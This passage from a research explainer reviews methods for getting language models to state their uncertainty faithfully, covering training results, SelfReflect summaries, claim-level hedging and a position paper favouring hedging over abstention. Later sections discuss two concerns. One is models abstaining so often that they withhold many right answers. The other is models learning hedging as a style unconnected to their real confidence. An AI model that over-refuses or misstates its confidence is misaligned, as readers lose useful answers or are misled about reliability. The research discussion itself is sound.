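With the specialised prompt, GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70, so two small trained models expressed their uncertainty more faithfully than much stronger models that were only prompted. The small models also outperformed Faithful Uncertainty Tuning by a wide margin, and this advantage held on subjects far from the training questions.

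It is less clear how much of this comes from the model's self-assessment. The new method gives faithful responses up to twice the weight even when the self-assessment is mediocre, while ordinary reinforcement learning gives them no extra weight, so comparing the two can't separate the benefit of self-assessment from the benefit of rewarding faithfulness more. For Llama, ordinary reinforcement learning also produced a better match between confidence and accuracy than the new method did.

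Unlike Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, reinforcement learning can also change the model's answers. A reward for matching scores to samples can raise faithfulness by improving the scores or by making the answers more uniform. The reward for correct answers also changes the answers, and Llama's accuracy rose from 31 to 41 per cent. After training, the model may therefore faithfully describe a different distribution of answers from the one it had before.

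### Which errors the hedge can reveal

The targets of these methods differ most when a model is consistently wrong.

| Method | What the stated confidence should match | Uses correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Accuracy on that type of question | Yes |
| Uncertainty Distillation | Accuracy of answers with the same share of samples | Yes |
| Faithful Uncertainty Tuning | Agreement with the model's other answers | No |
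| Metacognitive feedback | Mainly agreement with the model's other answers | Yes |

Suppose the engraver was born in Braga, but the model answers Porto 98 per cent of the time. Faithful Uncertainty Tuning would teach it to say that Porto is certain. If answers the model gives that often are right only 75 per cent of the time on labelled questions, Uncertainty Distillation would teach it to write "high confidence" instead of "very high confidence". That is more accurate on average, but the model would write the same phrase after every answer it gives that often, right or wrong, so the phrase wouldn't show that this particular answer is wrong.

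Eikema and colleagues accept that their method leaves confident errors in place. They regard correctness as a matter for the rest of training, and want the hedge to reflect only what the model's distribution contains. This lets anyone apply the method to questions whose answers nobody has checked, but a reader who sees "certain" will naturally think it refers to the engraver rather than the model.

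### Can a model list its possible answers?

"Possibly Porto" gives the model's confidence in one answer but leaves out the alternatives, Portimão and Braga. A fuller response would be "Most likely Porto, but it could be Portimão or Braga". Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025), in *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, tested whether models can summarise their own answer distributions in this way.

SelfReflect measures how well a summary captures the range of answers a model gives. It hides one word of a new response and has a second model guess the word twice, once with the summary as context and once with 50 sampled answers. Suppose the hidden word is the town in "She was born in ___" and the sampled answers name Porto, Portimão or Braga. Given those answers, the second model will divide its guess among the three towns. A good summary will produce the same division, but "She was born in Porto"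 will make it guess only Porto. The score is the average distance between the two sets of guesses, so lower is better. In tests on summaries of known quality, SelfReflect gave the better score on 94 per cent of questions to a complete summary over one that left out some possibilities and details.

Kirchhof and colleagues tested 16 models on 3,000 factual questions and compared four kinds of response: the ordinary greedy answer, a summary written on request, a summary written after reasoning about the possible answers, and a summary of 20 answers the model sampled beforehand. The table gives scores for four of the models, multiplied by 1,000.

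| Model | Greedy answer | Summary on request | After reasoning | From 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 4 14B | 92 | 92 | 93 | 84 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94 | 98 | 104 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 96 |

For most models, asking for a summary produced a worse description of the distribution of the model's answers than the plain answer did. One reason is that the plain answer is already the ideal summary when a model always gives the same answer, as Gemma did on 71 per cent of the questions. The models also listed alternatives that they would rarely give. On 36 per cent of questions, Qwen's summary after reasoning named several answers although its samples contained only one. Models trained for reasoning did no better.

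Summaries of actual samples were reliably better, and in one comparison scored about as well as summaries written by people. The models could therefore describe the spread of answers when given the samples, but they couldn't predict it from the prompt alone. Sampling first takes about three times as long as generating a greedy answer.

These results are compatible with the gains from training, because the 16 models had no training in describing their distributions, and naming every likely answer is harder than judging how often one answer would recur. Faithful Uncertainty Tuning in effect does the repeated sampling during training instead of when a user asks a question. Whether similar training could teach a model to list its alternatives as faithfully is still an open question. Kirchhof and colleagues cite two earlier attempts but argue that the language models used as judges couldn't detect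 small differences between summaries.

### Answers with several claims

Suppose someone asks for a short biography of an engraver. The model might be almost sure that she was Portuguese and worked in copper, but unsure where she was born. Answering "I don't know" would leave out what the model does know. A single hedge on the whole biography isn't much better, because it doesn't show the reader which part to check.

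The problem grows with the length of the response. If a response makes ten independent claims and each has a probability of 0.95, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. A system that showed only responses with at least a 90 per cent chance of being entirely right would hide this one, even though on average 9.5 of its ten claims would be true.

The measure by Yona and colleagues scores claims separately for this reason. In one of their examples, the answer states flatly that Barack Obama is an American politician but hedges the year of his birth. Their experiments and those on Faithful Uncertainty Tuning used only short answers. According to Eikema and colleagues, Band and colleagues had already trained a model in 2024 to hedge individual statements in long answers. The training combined supervised learning on summaries of several samples with reinforcement learning, and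 its target was correctness. The method with metacognitive feedback scores each sentence, which suits long answers better than one score for the whole response. But one score may still cover both a safe claim and a doubtful one, as in the sentence "She was a Portuguese engraver born in Porto."

Counting contradictions also becomes less reliable. Each short answer to the engraver question supports Porto, contradicts it, or declines to name a town. In a biography, most responses might not mention her teacher. If the model invents a teacher in one response and the other 20 don't mention one, nothing contradicts the invention, so its confidence is 1. Farquhar and colleagues avoided this in their test on biographies by asking the model new questions about each claim.

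Looking for doubt at the names themselves takes less compute. Kirchhof and colleagues describe a method by Fadeeva and colleagues that finds the tokens stating a fact in a long answer and uses their probabilities. In "She was born in Porto", the words "was born in" are certain. "Port" then has a probability of 0.765 and "o" has 0.615, so "Porto" has a probability of 0.47. This is Porto's share of the responses that name a town, and a program could underline just that word. The program has to use the probability of the whole name, because "Port" also begins "Portimão" and so has a higher probability than "Porto".

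The arithmetic is this simple only because the example has no other wordings. In a real biography, an earlier guess that the engraver trained in Porto could also make "Porto" look more certain as her birthplace. Fresh responses to the original question avoid this problem because they don't contain the guess.

### Less specific answers

A model that is unsure of the town can also name a larger area. In the engraver example, "northern Portugal" would cover Porto and Braga but not Portimão, which is in the south.

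| Statement | Share of all responses | Share of those naming a town |
|---|---|---|
| She was born in Porto | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| She was born in northern Portugal | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| She was born in a city in Portugal | 0.85 | 1.00 |

A broader statement is at least as probable as any narrower one it includes, so a model can gain confidence by giving up detail. If the figures in the last column are calibrated, a threshold of 0.5 allows "northern Portugal", while a threshold of 0.75 allows nothing more specific than "a city in Portugal". Either answer is more informative than "I don't know". But an answer can become too broad to be useful: "somewhere in Europe" is even more likely to be correct, but it helps hardly anyone.

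In 2024, Yona and colleagues tried a prompt that asked models to give a less specific answer if they were unsure of the details. The cMFG scores stayed between 0.51 and 0.54, no better than with the plain instruction. The prompt may still have made the answers more reliable. A model that named only the country whenever it was unsure of the town would be right much more often, but if it never hedged, it would still score about 0.5 because cMFG gives each band of confidence equal weight. A fairer test would measure how often the answers are right and how much detail they keep.

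### Hedging instead of abstaining

The position paper *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) argues that models should hedge doubtful answers, because a model that must either answer or abstain withholds too much of what it knows. Confidence scores have a limited ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, with AUROCs mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 in published tests on factual questions. The paper simulates a well-calibrated model that is wrong on 25 per cent of questions and has an AUROC of 0.71. To cut its error rate to 5 per cent by abstaining, the model would have to withhold 52 per cent of its right answers. With an AUROC of 0.85 it would still withhold about 28 per cent, and the loss falls below 5 per cent only when the AUROC reaches about 0.95.

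Hedging avoids the loss of right answers that abstaining causes. If a model has 100 answers, each with a calibrated confidence of 0.60, abstaining on all of them prevents 40 errors but withholds 60 right answers. If the model instead gives all 100 and says it is about 60 per cent sure of each, the reader gets the 60 right answers, and the 40 wrong ones come with a fair warning. Yona and colleagues propose reserving the word "hallucination" for errors that a model states with confidence, and treating a hedged error as a hypothesis. They compare this to the way patients trust a doctor who distinguishes a firm diagnosis from a suspicion.

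They also consider faithful uncertainty easier to achieve than eliminating errors. To hedge faithfully, a model only needs access to its own confidence, which its weights already determine, whereas avoiding every error would require it to know which of its answers are correct. Training results support this, although SelfReflect shows that prompting alone doesn't give models this access.

The new definition doesn't by itself make any answer more accurate. The reader of those 100 answers can't tell which 40 are wrong, and neither could the model. But hedging lets the reader, instead of the model, decide how much confidence is enough. Someone writing a pub quiz and someone writing a museum label can reasonably make different decisions about an answer marked "60 per cent sure", while a model that abstains has to choose one level of caution for both. This benefit depends on calibration as well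 as faithfulness, because both readers rely on the stated figure.

Hedging also stops being useful when a guess is very unlikely to be right, as with OLMo 2's "impossible" guesses. Giving the name then mostly distracts the reader, and abstaining loses almost nothing. A sensible policy would be to state confident answers plainly, hedge or broaden moderately confident ones, and abstain when no candidate has much support.

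### Misread hedges and learned styles

A hedge works only if the reader understands it as intended. In the survey data that Yona and colleagues used in 2024 to check their judge, people assigned a range of probabilities to the same phrase. The judge's scores broadly matched these ranges, but agreement on average doesn't help a reader whose idea of "likely" differs from the average. The high scores for Faithful Uncertainty Tuning also depend on a judge whose instructions used the same phrases as the training. An ordinary reader doesn't know that "quite likely" is supposed to mean 70 to 80 per cent and "likely" 55 to 70.

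Numbers are less ambiguous than hedges. When Eikema and colleagues trained a version of OLMo 2 to output its confidence as a number, it scored 0.81 on PopQA, slightly higher than the 0.78 for hedges. A program could then turn the number into words that suit each reader. The method with metacognitive feedback already estimates confidence and chooses the wording in separate steps, so its developers can change the wording without retraining the model.

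Readers may also dislike hedges. Hager and colleagues cite evidence that the people who rate responses prefer texts with fewer signs of uncertainty, so preference training could remove the hedges that other training has added. The position paper replies that hedges can be local, such as a flag on one date or one line of code. In a user study by Kim and colleagues, cited by Yona and colleagues (2024), expressing uncertainty in ordinary language reduced people's over-reliance on a model. Preference ratings don't capture this benefit because they measure only how much people like a response.

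A more basic objection is that a model may learn hedging as a style. For example, it could hedge whenever a question contains a rare name, without using its confidence in the particular answer. The position paper names this as a fundamental risk. On PopQA, such a habit would score well, because models are less consistent about obscure subjects. Lin and colleagues checked for something similar by predicting confidence from simple features of each sum, such as the number of digits. These predictions did worse than GPT-3's stated confidence on both test sets, although on one the squared error differed by less than a percentage point.

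The results with metacognitive feedback make the rare-name explanation less likely, since a model trained on PopQA also stated its confidence faithfully on mathematics problems, which seldom contain names. The model could still be using other signs that a question is hard. Comparing several answers to the same question would be more informative. A model that hedges by style should express the same doubt about Porto as about Braga, while a faithful one should express more doubt about Braga. The sampled answers in Eikema and colleagues' paper differ in this way. In five samples about who directed *Anything Else*, OLMo 2 named Woody Allen four times and called him "certain", "very likely" or "quite likely". It called the one other name "almost impossible".

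A hedge that is faithful at first can become outdated. Fixed training examples record what the model was unsure of when the researchers sampled it, but later training may teach it the missing fact or make it forget one it knew. The position paper calls this the bootstrapping paradox. Reinforcement learning reduces the problem by drawing new samples as the model changes, but only while that training continues. Researchers could test this directly by teaching a trained model where the engraver was born, without mentioning confidence, and checking whether "possibly" disappears from its answer.
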